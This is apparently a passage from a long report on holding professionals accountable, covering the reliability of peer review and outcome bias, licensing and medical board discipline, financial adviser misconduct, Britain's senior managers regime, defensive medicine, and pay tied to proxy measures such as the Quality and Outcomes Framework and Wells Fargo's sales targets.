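That is better than usual. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of this kind. In the nine that reported how reliably a single review distinguished preventable deaths from others, the median reliability was 0.33 and the range was 0.10 to 0.50.

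Averaging several independent reviews gives a more reliable judgment. If one review has reliability R, the average of n reviews has reliability nR/(1 + (n − 1)R). Manaseki-Holland and colleagues treat 0.35 as typical for a single review. At that level, reaching 0.8 takes 8 reviews of the same case, and reaching 0.9, which is often recommended when the stakes are high, takes 17. They note that this is far more reviews than are commonly used in legal cases or in decisions about doctors' credentials.

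These figures may make professional discipline look worse than it is. Disciplinary panels hear evidence and argue with each other, while most of these reviewers read files alone. The reviewers also had to judge whether the patient would have lived if the care had been different, which is particularly difficult. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, members of a hospital committee agreed well on whether care had harmed a patient, but their agreement on whether the harm was preventable was only fair. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest that reviewers should perhaps rate the quality of care instead of estimating preventable deaths, which would be closer to what a disciplinary panel has to do.

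### What happens when the judge knows the ending

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions, including the heart operation with the 8% death rate. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to operate scored an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students knew the odds in both versions, so they didn't have to guess what the physician had known.

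Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Participants rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher when it succeeded, which is a large gap. Even those who said outcomes should not count rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

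Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey ruled it out by stating the odds, but a real panel seldom has exact odds and can easily make both errors. It may decide that the practitioner should have foreseen the harm, and also think worse of the decision simply because harm followed.

Professionals can judge the same care differently depending on its outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They gave the cases to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed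 to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

Knowing the outcome of a decision can move its score across a pass mark. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The average score was 6.26 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one.

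Outcome bias may affect judgments of excellent care less than judgments of mediocre care. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, emergency doctors and family doctors judged care more harshly after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case in which the bad outcome was rare and the doctors recognised that it was rare. This is somewhat reassuring for careful doctors whose patients die, but disciplinary panels mostly see cases in which the care was open to some criticism.

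### Whether better procedures help

Defenders of peer judgement reply that these faults come from sloppy procedure, and that structured criteria, several raters and hiding the outcome would fix most of them. I'd make the narrower claim that each remedy fixes a different fault.

Structure helps. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues report that reviewers are more reliable when they work through each phase of care on a form before giving an overall verdict. Doctors in English hospitals agreed much more closely when they checked records against explicit criteria than when they gave an overall rating. But a checklist misses whatever its writers did not foresee, and it brings back the multitask problem once people know what is on it. Looser structure also has limits. Hogan and colleagues used experienced doctors, a day of training, written guidance, a standard form and expert advice, yet agreement between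 reviewers was only 0.45.

Using several raters reduces random disagreement, but reliability also depends on how an organisation divides its reviews among files. With 200 reviews per hospital, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.48 for comparing hospitals if two people read each of 100 files, and 0.78 if ten people read each of 20. Averaging does not remove an error that all the raters share. For example, reviewers who all know that the patient died may agree closely and all be too harsh.

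Only hiding the outcome deals with that error directly. In the experiments, the two versions differed only in their endings, so reviewers who never saw the ending could not have been swayed by it. There is much less evidence from practice. None of the 23 studies hid the outcome, since the researchers had picked the cases because the patients died. Someone outside the panel could cut each file off at the moment of decision and mix in files from cases that ended well, so that receiving a file would not suggest that something had gone wrong. Reviewing those added files would also expose some of the careless doctors whose patients lived. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, given how Aiyer and colleagues' participants behaved.

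### Conditions for relying on peer judgement

The evidence suggests six conditions, and anyone can check them for a given occupation before giving a panel power over people's pay or careers.

1. Practitioners share a norm that predates the case. Ask several of them separately which checks a job requires, and compare the answers.
2. Practitioners record their reasons as they work. Pick ten finished jobs at random and see whether an outsider can reconstruct what the person knew, checked and doubted.
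3. The reviewers know the work and have nothing to gain from the verdict. Look for reviewers who are friends, rivals or managers of the person under review.
4. Reviewers agree. Have several of them judge the same files independently, calculate the reliability of one review, and work out how many reviews a serious sanction would need. A single reading may be good enough for friendly advice.
5. The ending does not drive the verdict. Give half of the reviewers a file with a good outcome and the other half the same file with a bad one, then compare their ratings.
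6. Whoever promises a reward has more to lose by breaking the promise than by paying. Find out how long the two sides expect to deal with each other, whether newcomers hear about broken promises, and whether people who did good unmeasured work in past years actually got the money.

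## Licences and disciplinary sanctions

A panel's finding matters to a professional mainly because of the consequences that may follow, the most serious of which is losing their licence. Licensing affects conduct by keeping some applicants out of an occupation and by giving everyone admitted a licence they could lose.

### The licence as a filter

Patients who cannot tell good doctors from bad ones will pay them all about the same. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, reports the economist Hayne Leland's conclusion that the most able people then choose other careers, where their ability is visible and better paid, and the average doctor gets worse. In Leland's analysis, a minimum standard excludes the least skilled and raises fees, which brings some able people back. He still preferred certification to licensing, because certification also informs patients but lets them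 choose a cheaper practitioner.

Licensing can also lower the quality of work. If it makes electricians expensive, more people will wire their own kitchens, and the average kitchen may become less safe even though every licensed electrician is competent.

An exam tests what a candidate knows but, as Svorny points out, cannot screen out people who will later cheat their patients. An American medical licence also does not limit doctors to the field they trained in, so an eye specialist can legally perform heart surgery.

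Doctors' behaviour during training gives some indication of whether they will later be disciplined. *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis et al., 2004) compared 68 graduates of one Californian medical school whom the state board later disciplined with 196 similar graduates who had not been disciplined. Researchers who did not know which group a student belonged to searched the student files for serious criticism of conduct, such as a comment that the student needed constant reminders to do ward duties. They found it in 38% of the disciplined doctors' files and 19% of the others. Poor grades and low admission scores did not predict discipline.

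Despite this difference, serious criticism in a student's file would be a poor test of who should enter the profession. The board disciplined about 1% of the school's graduates. At that rate, 1,000 graduates would include 11 whom the board later disciplined, about four of whom would have had serious criticism in their files. About 188 doctors whom the board never disciplined would also have had such criticism. A school that expelled every criticised student would lose about 45 of these doctors for each future offender it kept out. The school instead uses such reports to decide which students need help, and dismisses students only in severe cases.

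### The licence as something to lose

Svorny compares a licence to an efficiency wage, which is pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Workers who receive an efficiency wage have a reason to behave well, because they would lose the extra pay if they were dismissed. A licence can give the same reason to people who have no single employer, because the extra income it brings acts as a bond that they forfeit by misbehaving.

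Suppose a licence adds $30,000 a year to someone's income for 20 years. With future income discounted at 5% a year, the licence is worth:

30,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰)/0.05 ≈ $374,000

If misconduct carries a 2% chance that the board finds out and revokes the licence, the expected loss is 2% of $374,000, or about $7,500. A holder who cared only about money would turn down a $5,000 bribe and take a $10,000 one. Most professionals would turn down both because they care about more than money, but the threat of losing the licence matters most for those who wouldn't.

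| Situation | Value of the licence | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $374,000 | 2% | $7,500 |
| Board detects more misconduct | $374,000 | 10% | $37,400 |
| Licence adds $60,000 a year | $748,000 | 2% | $15,000 |
| Good job available without a licence, so the licence adds only $10,000 a year | $125,000 | 2% | $2,500 |
| Five years left before retirement | $130,000 | 2% | $2,600 |
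| New licence in another state after one year | $28,600 | 2% | $570 |

Better detection increases an offender's expected loss without making services more expensive, apart from the cost of the inspectors. To deter misconduct that gains the offender $50,000, the board in the starting case would have to catch about 13% of offenders. The expected loss falls if another state will issue a new licence after a year, because the offender then loses only one year's extra income, so almost any bribe is worth taking.

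Carelessness usually brings much smaller gains than fraud. An engineer who skips a check may save an hour, worth perhaps $150. Even a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $374,000 has an expected cost of $187, which is more than that. So the threat of losing a licence could, in principle, prevent a lot of carelessness that boards hardly ever detect. But this would require boards to end a career over one skipped check, which few would be willing to do.

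Svorny argues that a fine may not impose the same loss in practice, because people can hide their assets or go bankrupt, which limits what a court can collect. Certification does not solve this problem either, because uncertified competitors can enter the market and drive prices down until there is little extra income to lose.

The bond can come from a return on training rather than from monopoly profits. Svorny gives the example of trainee accountants in California, who worked long hours for low pay for two years to qualify. Their higher pay later was partly a return on those two years, and an accountant who lost the licence would lose the rest of that return.

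A taxi permit can act as a bond against conduct that would otherwise be hard to control. When a city fixes fares, drivers prefer trips to places where they are likely to find a passenger for the return journey, but the city requires them to accept everyone. Permits are worth a great deal in many American cities, and the economists Gallick and Sisk suggested that the risk of losing one keeps drivers from refusing the less profitable trips. Refusals are also easier to detect because the annoyed passenger may report them.

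### Whether licensing raises quality

The best evidence that licensing can improve outcomes comes from American midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes elsewhere in the same years, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. That is roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, from an average of about 650. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If licensing affected only the women they attended and did not change that share, deaths among those women fell by about 18%.

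Health was improving for many reasons at the time, so the researchers tested other explanations for the reduction in maternal deaths. These deaths were not already falling faster in states that were about to pass a law. Licensing was also unrelated to deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus outside childbirth, which should have fallen too if doctors and nurses had simply become better at preventing infection. The reduction in maternal deaths was 6–7% in about the first two years and 8–11% after five years, as one might expect if new requirements gradually changed who practised and how.

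Midwifery was also unusually well suited to licensing. Childbed fever, an infection that birth attendants could spread on their hands and clothes, caused 38% of maternal deaths in this period. Cleanliness is much easier to teach and require than good judgement. Some states had demanding requirements, such as California's midwifery course and exam, while Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. The result does not show how much of the benefit came from keeping some people out of midwifery, from training midwives, or from midwives' fear of losing their licence.

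A licensing rule for accountants had less encouraging results. American states used to require 120 semester hours of college, usually four years, for a licence as a certified public accountant. From 1983 onward, they raised this to 150 hours, in different years. Barrios (2021) found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* that the change reduced the number of first-time candidates for the licensing exam by 15%. The rule discouraged strong candidates, who would have passed all four parts at one sitting, as well as weak ones, who would have failed all four.

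To see whether the accountants who qualified were better, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 of them. Those who qualified under the new rule did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer with their firms. Their job descriptions, which Barrios used as a sample of their writing, were slightly shorter and no more complex. Résumés are a rough guide to audit quality, and people write their own. But accountants with a master's degree did get promoted faster, so the data could reveal at least some differences in training.

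In later research described in Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*, the 150-hour rule did not reduce misconduct either. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others. *RIP, 150-hour rule* (Vien, 2026) reports that 38 states have opened other routes to the licence since 2025, typically replacing the extra coursework with a second year of work experience.

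These results are compatible because the midwives went from no regulation to some, while the accountants already had a degree requirement, an exam and a licensing board when the states added another year of study. The extra year could be in almost any subject, and many candidates took no more accounting than before.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examined tradespeople on a large American home-improvement website. Customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether the site had verified a licence. States with stricter licensing requirements had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied. This is good evidence about work that customers can see, but weaker evidence about electrical work, because a homeowner may be satisfied with dangerous wiring that is hidden behind a wall.

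### The objection that licences protect incomes

Milton Friedman and other economists have long argued that licensing mainly benefits existing licence holders by keeping competitors out and raising prices. Svorny lists studies of optometrists, dentists, plumbers, estate agents and others in which stricter licensing was associated with higher prices, costs or earnings. She warns that licensing may not be the cause in some of these studies, since richer customers may want stricter standards and also pay more.

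Professions commonly exempt their existing members when they raise entry requirements. In 1988, 84% of the American accounting institute's voting members supported requiring 150 hours of college for new members. The voters would not have to go back to college, and they would face fewer competitors. They may also have believed that accountants needed more education, but one cannot tell from the vote which motive mattered more.

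Svorny replies that the high income has a purpose, because a professional whose licence paid no more than the next best job would lose nothing if a board revoked it. She extends the argument to practices that critics found especially offensive, such as doctors' past bans on advertising and their agreements on prices, which may have helped keep high what a doctor stood to lose with the licence.

The reply is reasonable, but it could justify almost any increase in professional incomes. If 1,000 professionals each earn an extra $30,000 a year and their customers pay for all of it, the threat also costs those customers $30 million a year. American medical boards take serious action against fewer than one doctor in 1,000 each year. A very effective threat would seldom need to be carried out, so this low rate could be a sign of success, but it could equally mean that the boards are not looking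 for misconduct.

Training requirements can also affect both pay within a profession and members' options outside it. In research described by Chicago Booth, Anthony Le and Parth Shah found that accountants under stricter accounting course requirements were much less likely to move to jobs outside accounting and also earned less. Worse outside options increase the loss from being struck off, while lower pay inside the profession reduces it, so the net effect is unclear.

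### How often medical boards punish

Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* counts actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. It leaves out probation because boards cannot enforce most of its conditions. The national average was 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Among boards with at least 5,000 licensed doctors, Ohio's had the highest rate, at 1.82, and neighbouring Indiana's had the lowest, at 0.17.

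Oshel and Steinbrook, who wrote the ranking for the consumer group Public Citizen, see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors behave 11 times worse than Indiana's, and attribute the difference to the boards. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) note in *Empowering Change* that not everyone accepts such comparisons as evidence of a problem in a particular state. For example, a board might take fewer formal actions because it deals with problems earlier.

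Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* describes a study by two University of Michigan researchers, who used a statistical method that makes the rates of small states less erratic. They still found a fourfold range in 2010–2014, from 0.64 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in New York to 2.71 in Delaware. By 2021–2023, Delaware was near the bottom of Public Citizen's ranking, with seven serious actions in three years. The study and the ranking used different methods, but it seems unlikely that Delaware's doctors improved that much in a decade.

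A board's resources and independence explain part of the variation in how often boards discipline doctors. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2010) followed changes in board structure between 1993 and 2003. Boards disciplined doctors more often when they were larger, had more staff, or were organisationally independent of the state government. Public oversight and political control of the budget made no apparent difference. More frequent discipline is not necessarily better, but boards cannot discipline doctors over complaints that nobody has time to investigate.

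In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) blame the design of American boards. Busy volunteers from the accused person's own profession, who have little training in law or regulation, make the final decision. The British system relies more on legal expertise, written guidance on decisions and people from outside the profession. Allensworth and Gallagher compared cases from Britain and one American state and found the British outcomes harsher and, in their view, more appropriate.

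Reform has been slow. McIntosh and colleagues helped board members agree on 56 recommendations for dealing with the worst offenders, and in 2024 they ran a workshop on putting these into practice. More than 100 people attended. Five months later, 19 of them answered a survey, and five said their board had adopted at least one recommendation.

These rates don't measure the chance that a guilty doctor gets caught, because most doctors have done nothing to deserve punishment. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a government study of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, in American hospitals in October 2008. It estimated that 59,000 of them suffered preventable harm that month, and that nearly half of the harm involved substandard care. At that rate, there would be more than 300,000 such cases a year. In 2021–2023 the boards took about 1,250 serious actions a year, for every kind of offence and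 patients of every age. As a rough comparison, that is less than one action for every 200 cases. Many of the cases must have involved nurses, tired teams or missing equipment rather than a culpable doctor, but the 2% in the example still looks too high for ordinary poor care.

### Poor judgement and provable offences

Boards and regulators find some kinds of misconduct much easier to prove than others. A doctor who sells prescriptions leaves pharmacy records, but two experts can disagree over the file of a doctor who considered the wrong diagnosis for an hour too long. The low agreement between reviewers makes a severe sanction hard to justify in such cases.

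The available figures suggest that provable offences make up most disciplinary cases. Svorny cites critics of American medical boards who complained in the 1980s that most actions concerned drug prescribing or the doctor's own use of alcohol or drugs, and were unrelated to competence. At the Antwerp Bar in the same decade, a lawyer could apparently give mediocre advice for years without being disciplined. The most common grounds for discipline were personal failings, such as drunk driving and unpaid debts, or improper conduct toward the bar, such as answering its letters late.

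Papadakis and colleagues classified the main violation in 65 of their 68 cases as unprofessional behaviour, a category that included negligence. Without negligence, the share was still over half. Some of the negligence was probably easy to prove as well. Their example of it is an anaesthetist who ignores repeated calls from nurses about a patient struggling to breathe, rather than one who makes a difficult decision that turns out badly.

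Common allegations against American financial advisers include misrepresentation, unauthorised trading and fraud. An investigator can check account records for a trade the client never approved, but it is much harder to show that an adviser recommended a mediocre fund out of laziness.

These figures come from different decades and count different things, so they do not give a precise share for any profession. But they suggest that disciplinary systems sanction poor judgement mostly when it is extreme or accompanied by a clear breach of a rule. An AI team that raised its benchmark score and ignored a worrying test result would probably have broken no rule.

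### What happens to offenders

A sanction that removes an offender can protect the public, but only if the offender stays out of the profession. Financial advisers provide unusually good evidence because American regulators publish their employment and disciplinary histories. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) summarises research on about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that 7% of all advisers had a record of misconduct, as did about one in ten of those who regularly dealt with clients.

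Employers reacted quite strongly to misconduct. In the year after it, 48% of the advisers responsible left their jobs, compared with 19% of other advisers. But about half of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly three quarters of all offenders still worked in the industry the following year. Those who moved tended to join firms that already employed more offenders and punished misconduct less.

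In the bond example, a 2% chance of discovery produced an expected loss of $7,500 because discovery always ended the career. If only one discovered offender in four has to leave the occupation, the expected loss falls to about $1,900. This estimate leaves out any pay cut for those who find new jobs, and it counts as punishment some departures that would have happened anyway.

Firms that hire offenders need customers, who could check the public disciplinary records. Matvos and Seru suggest that many customers do not know the records exist or cannot interpret them. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education.

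Firms also punished male and female advisers differently. After misconduct, 54% of men kept their jobs, compared with 45% of women, although women's misconduct tended to cost their firms less. The gap disappeared at firms with equal numbers of male and female executives. These findings are a serious objection to giving employers more discretion in discipline.

Disciplined doctors and lawyers also tend to move to less desirable jobs rather than leave the profession. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Rebecca Allensworth, describes how disciplined doctors lose access to insurers and good hospitals, then find work where employers cannot be choosy. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons had a serious disciplinary record, eight times the average rate for the state. Others open solo practices, where no colleague or hospital committee sees their work.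 A board that puts a doctor on probation may therefore move the risk to patients who are less able to complain.

A doctor whose licence has been revoked in one state may still be able to practise in another. Wisconsin revoked the licence of the neurosurgeon John Henry Schneider after a patient died from a combination of drugs he had prescribed. He still had a licence in Montana, and a federal veterans' hospital in Iowa broke its own rules by hiring him. More of his operations went wrong there before he resigned. Boards can pay $2 per doctor for automatic notice of new entries in the national database of sanctions and malpractice payments, but only three boards do.

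### Removing offenders and deterring others

Removing offenders would prevent a good deal of harm even if it deterred nobody else. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit misconduct as comparable colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders, and removing them from the industry after their first offence would have prevented the later ones.

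Deterrence means that people who have not offended decide not to. To measure it, researchers would have to see whether these people's conduct improves when detection or penalties increase. The disciplinary rates cannot show this, because a board that punishes more doctors may have become stricter, or its doctors may have become worse. If a stricter board deterred misconduct, its rate would eventually fall, and it would drop in Public Citizen's ranking.

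Law and Hansen's study shares this limitation because it explains how often boards act and does not measure how doctors behave. Differences between financial firms also do not show whether discipline deters misconduct. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with fewer than one in 36 at USAA. USAA may have deterred misconduct through stricter discipline, or it may have hired more honest advisers.

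A better test would compare the care of similar patients on either side of the Ohio-Indiana border before and after one state's board changed its policy. The midwife study has that kind of design, but the laws it examines introduced the filter and the threat of losing the licence together, so it cannot separate their effects. The case for sanctions as a deterrent, at least to careless work, therefore rests more on the logic of the bond than on observed changes in behaviour.

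Larger penalties may also make punishment less likely. Members of licensing boards know that even mild public discipline can wreck a career. If a panel can choose only between a reprimand and a penalty that costs the practitioner $374,000, it may only reprimand a careless practitioner. It might be more willing to impose a three-month suspension, which would cost the practitioner much less. In the calculation above, making punishment ten times as likely offsets making the penalty a tenth as large.

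### Making named managers answerable

Licences work best where one person clearly did the work, which is rare in large organisations. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

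A bank's most senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager for failing to take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take. The test resembles the standard of care, applied to supervising other people's work.

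Below them are employees who could do serious harm to the firm or its customers. The firm itself must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs. This certification is compulsory and has little in common with the voluntary certification of programmers. Most other staff have to follow basic rules of conduct, such as acting with integrity.

Parliament first planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the requirement before it took effect. The regulator therefore has to prove that they did not. This protects managers who made a defensible decision that ended badly, but it also makes cases about poor judgement harder for the regulator to win.

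Two fines show the range of conduct that the regime can punish. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. His act was specific and fairly easy to prove. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. His case is much closer to the unmeasured tasks in this report, because he was at fault for not asking enough questions before the launch.

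The evidence on the regime's overall effect is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms and managers surveyed thought that behaviour had improved, but people tend to answer favourably when their regulator asks about a regime. Banks also entered the regime at the same time, so there was no similar group of British banks outside it for comparison.

In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the burden of the regime. It planned, among other things, to remove the annual certification requirement from legislation, so that the regulators could replace it with something more flexible, and to require advance approval for fewer appointments. A named senior manager would still answer for each important area.

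### Defensive practice

Someone who fears punishment can take better care, or can do things that merely look good in a later investigation. Defensive practice is work that protects the practitioner more than the client. For example, a doctor may order a scan that the patient almost certainly does not need, or refuse a difficult patient whose treatment could go wrong.

Even a slight fear of losing a licence can lead a doctor to order an unnecessary scan. Suppose a scan costs $1,000 and would reveal a dangerous condition in one patient in 10,000. If the doctor skips it and the patient has the condition, there is a 5% chance that the doctor loses a licence worth $374,000. The doctor's expected loss from skipping the scan is less than $2, but that is enough reason to order it because the doctor does not pay the $1,000. The scan is worth its cost only if finding the condition is worth at least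 $10 million.

Most research on defensive practice concerns lawsuits rather than licensing boards. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), and 93% said they practised defensively. Over 40% had restricted their work in the previous three years, for example by dropping risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. These doctors worked in the specialties most exposed to lawsuits, during a crisis in malpractice insurance. They also had an interest in showing that the law was harming patients.

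In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) examined doctors' actual behaviour. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. The researchers found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So defensive medicine is real, but at least in this setting it was far less extensive than one might infer from the 93% figure.

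Managers can practise defensively too. A British senior manager has good reason to record the steps taken to supervise each project. The record is useful if keeping it makes the manager ask whether a supplier is ready, but much less useful if staff spend the week before a launch collecting signatures. In the ten-day case, a manager with a licence at stake might order every standard safety test but never ask for an explanation of the altered tests, because an investigator would notice a missing standard test more easily than a question the manager didn't ask.

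## Bonuses, deferred pay and clawback

An employer could pay that manager to ask the question instead of threatening the manager's licence. Nobody can count good questions, so the bonus has to depend on something else. Suppose a company wants its lift engineers to check properly for worn cables. It could pay for a proxy, which is a number that tends to rise when people do the work well, such as the number of completed inspection forms. It could base the bonus on a senior engineer's judgement of the work. Or it could hold the bonus for three years and cancel it if a cable that the engineer passed turns out to have been worn.

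Each of these methods can fail. An engineer can fill in forms without leaving the van, and the senior engineer may be a friend. Deferred pay makes a careful engineer wait three years for money they could still lose through bad luck.

### Paying British doctors by points

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in 2004, is the main test of basing professionals' pay on proxy measures. It linked up to 25% of British family doctors' income to 146 indicators, according to Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. Seventy indicators concerned organisation and patients' experience, and 76 were clinical. Most of the clinical indicators counted steps in care, such as measuring a patient's blood pressure, and ten counted results, such as getting blood pressure under control.

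For most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it met the target for 40% of eligible patients, and nothing extra above an upper threshold. If that threshold was 90%, a practice that met the target for 65%, halfway between the two, earned half the points. In 2007 a point was worth about £125 to a practice, and the maximum of 1,000 points came to £31,000 per doctor. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target made no sense, such as the terminally ill.

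Doran and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 42 activities, 23 that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not. They used data from April 2000 to March 2003 to project each activity's trend, then compared the projections with what the practices recorded after payments began. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Activities | Number | First year of payments | Third year |
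|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurements and tests | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurements and tests | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year figures for unrewarded work are not statistically significant, but both third-year shortfalls are. This is a mild case of the pattern that the multitask problem predicts, since doctors did no less of the unrewarded work than before. They recorded treatment for 45% of osteoporosis patients before the scheme and 59% in its third year, but would have reached 73% had the earlier trend continued.

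The size of the shortfall depends on how much one trusts the projections. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% to 46% in two years. The method assumes that it would have reached 91% four years later, but it reached only 78%. Neglect may explain some of that gap, but improvement this fast often slows anyway. Doran and colleagues could not test this because the scheme began everywhere at once, leaving no unpaid practices for comparison.

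A 2025 systematic review in the *BMJ* combined the studies of the scheme and found that recorded quality on the rewarded activities was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. When the health service later withdrew payments for some activities, recorded quality fell by 10.7 points at first and then by 12.8.

If the payments had added less than one point after three years, stopping them should not have caused a drop of more than ten. Perhaps the trend would have flattened without the money, in which case the payments added more than 0.7 points. Perhaps the payments had weakened doctors' own motivation. Or perhaps doctors treated patients much as before but stopped recording it.

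### Better care or better records

The rewarded activities that increased most were easy to record. Five of the six largest increases were in noting whether a patient smoked. Among patients who had had a stroke, the share whose smoking status was recorded rose from 35% in 2002–03 to 86% two years later. It had already reached 64% in the year between, when practices knew the targets but could not yet earn anything for meeting them. Doctors may have started asking more patients whether they smoked, or started writing down answers they were already getting.

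Doran and colleagues checked whether the numbers had risen only because record-keeping had changed. If so, numbers that practices recorded themselves should have risen more than numbers from a laboratory. They found no consistent difference. They suggest two other reasons why progress stalled after the first year: practices may have reached the limit of what was possible, or they may have passed the upper thresholds and had no more money to earn.

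Evidence from the withdrawal of payments is clearer. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 indicators that England stopped paying doctors for in 2014. Within a year, records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, and thyroid tests fell by 12 points. The fall in thyroid tests was probably a real loss of care, because their results enter the patient's file automatically. Much of the far larger fall in advice was probably a drop in record-keeping, though nobody can say how much.

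Patient survival is a tougher test. Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared British death rates with those of similar countries and found no significant reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted. The scheme may still have had a benefit too small to show in national statistics, and better monitoring can help patients even when it doesn't extend their lives.

### Wells Fargo's product count

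Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with customers, and they measured this by counting the products each household held. The target was eight per household. Branch workers could raise the count by finding a customer who needed a savings account, but it was quicker to open one without the customer's knowledge, and staff did so.

In 2017 Wells Fargo estimated that its staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Its independent directors reported the same year that misconduct grew as sales targets became harder to meet, and that it was worst each January, when a sales campaign set higher daily goals.

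To check the count of new accounts, the bank also tracked whether customers put money into them, because an empty account was probably unwanted. Some employees got round this by briefly moving a customer's money into the new account. Over about five years the bank dismissed some 5,300 people for such practices, but this mostly changed who cheated, because many employees could not meet the sales goals honestly. The bank kept those goals until October 2016, after regulators had announced their penalties.

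The product count was a worse proxy than most of the doctors' indicators because an employee could create the number alone, whereas a blood test result requires a patient to turn up and a laboratory to report it.

### Bonuses for having no accidents

Workers can also earn a bonus for few injuries by not reporting the injuries they have. Suppose each of 20 workers on a site gets £200 for a month without a reported injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist then costs the crew £4,000, and the whole crew will know who reported it.

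A large share of work injuries and illnesses can go unreported where managers aim for zero reports. Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed 98 workers doing similar industrial jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal. Interviews with managers showed that their goal of no reported injuries had created obstacles to reporting.

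Safety bonuses may discourage workers from reporting injuries, but it is unclear how much. Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) asked about 1,000 American apprentice carpenters about safety rewards and punishments at work. Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined injured workers, but the researchers found little evidence that rewards affected it. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found little research on the question, though several experts thought that prizes for low injury rates discouraged reporting. The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that prizes do.

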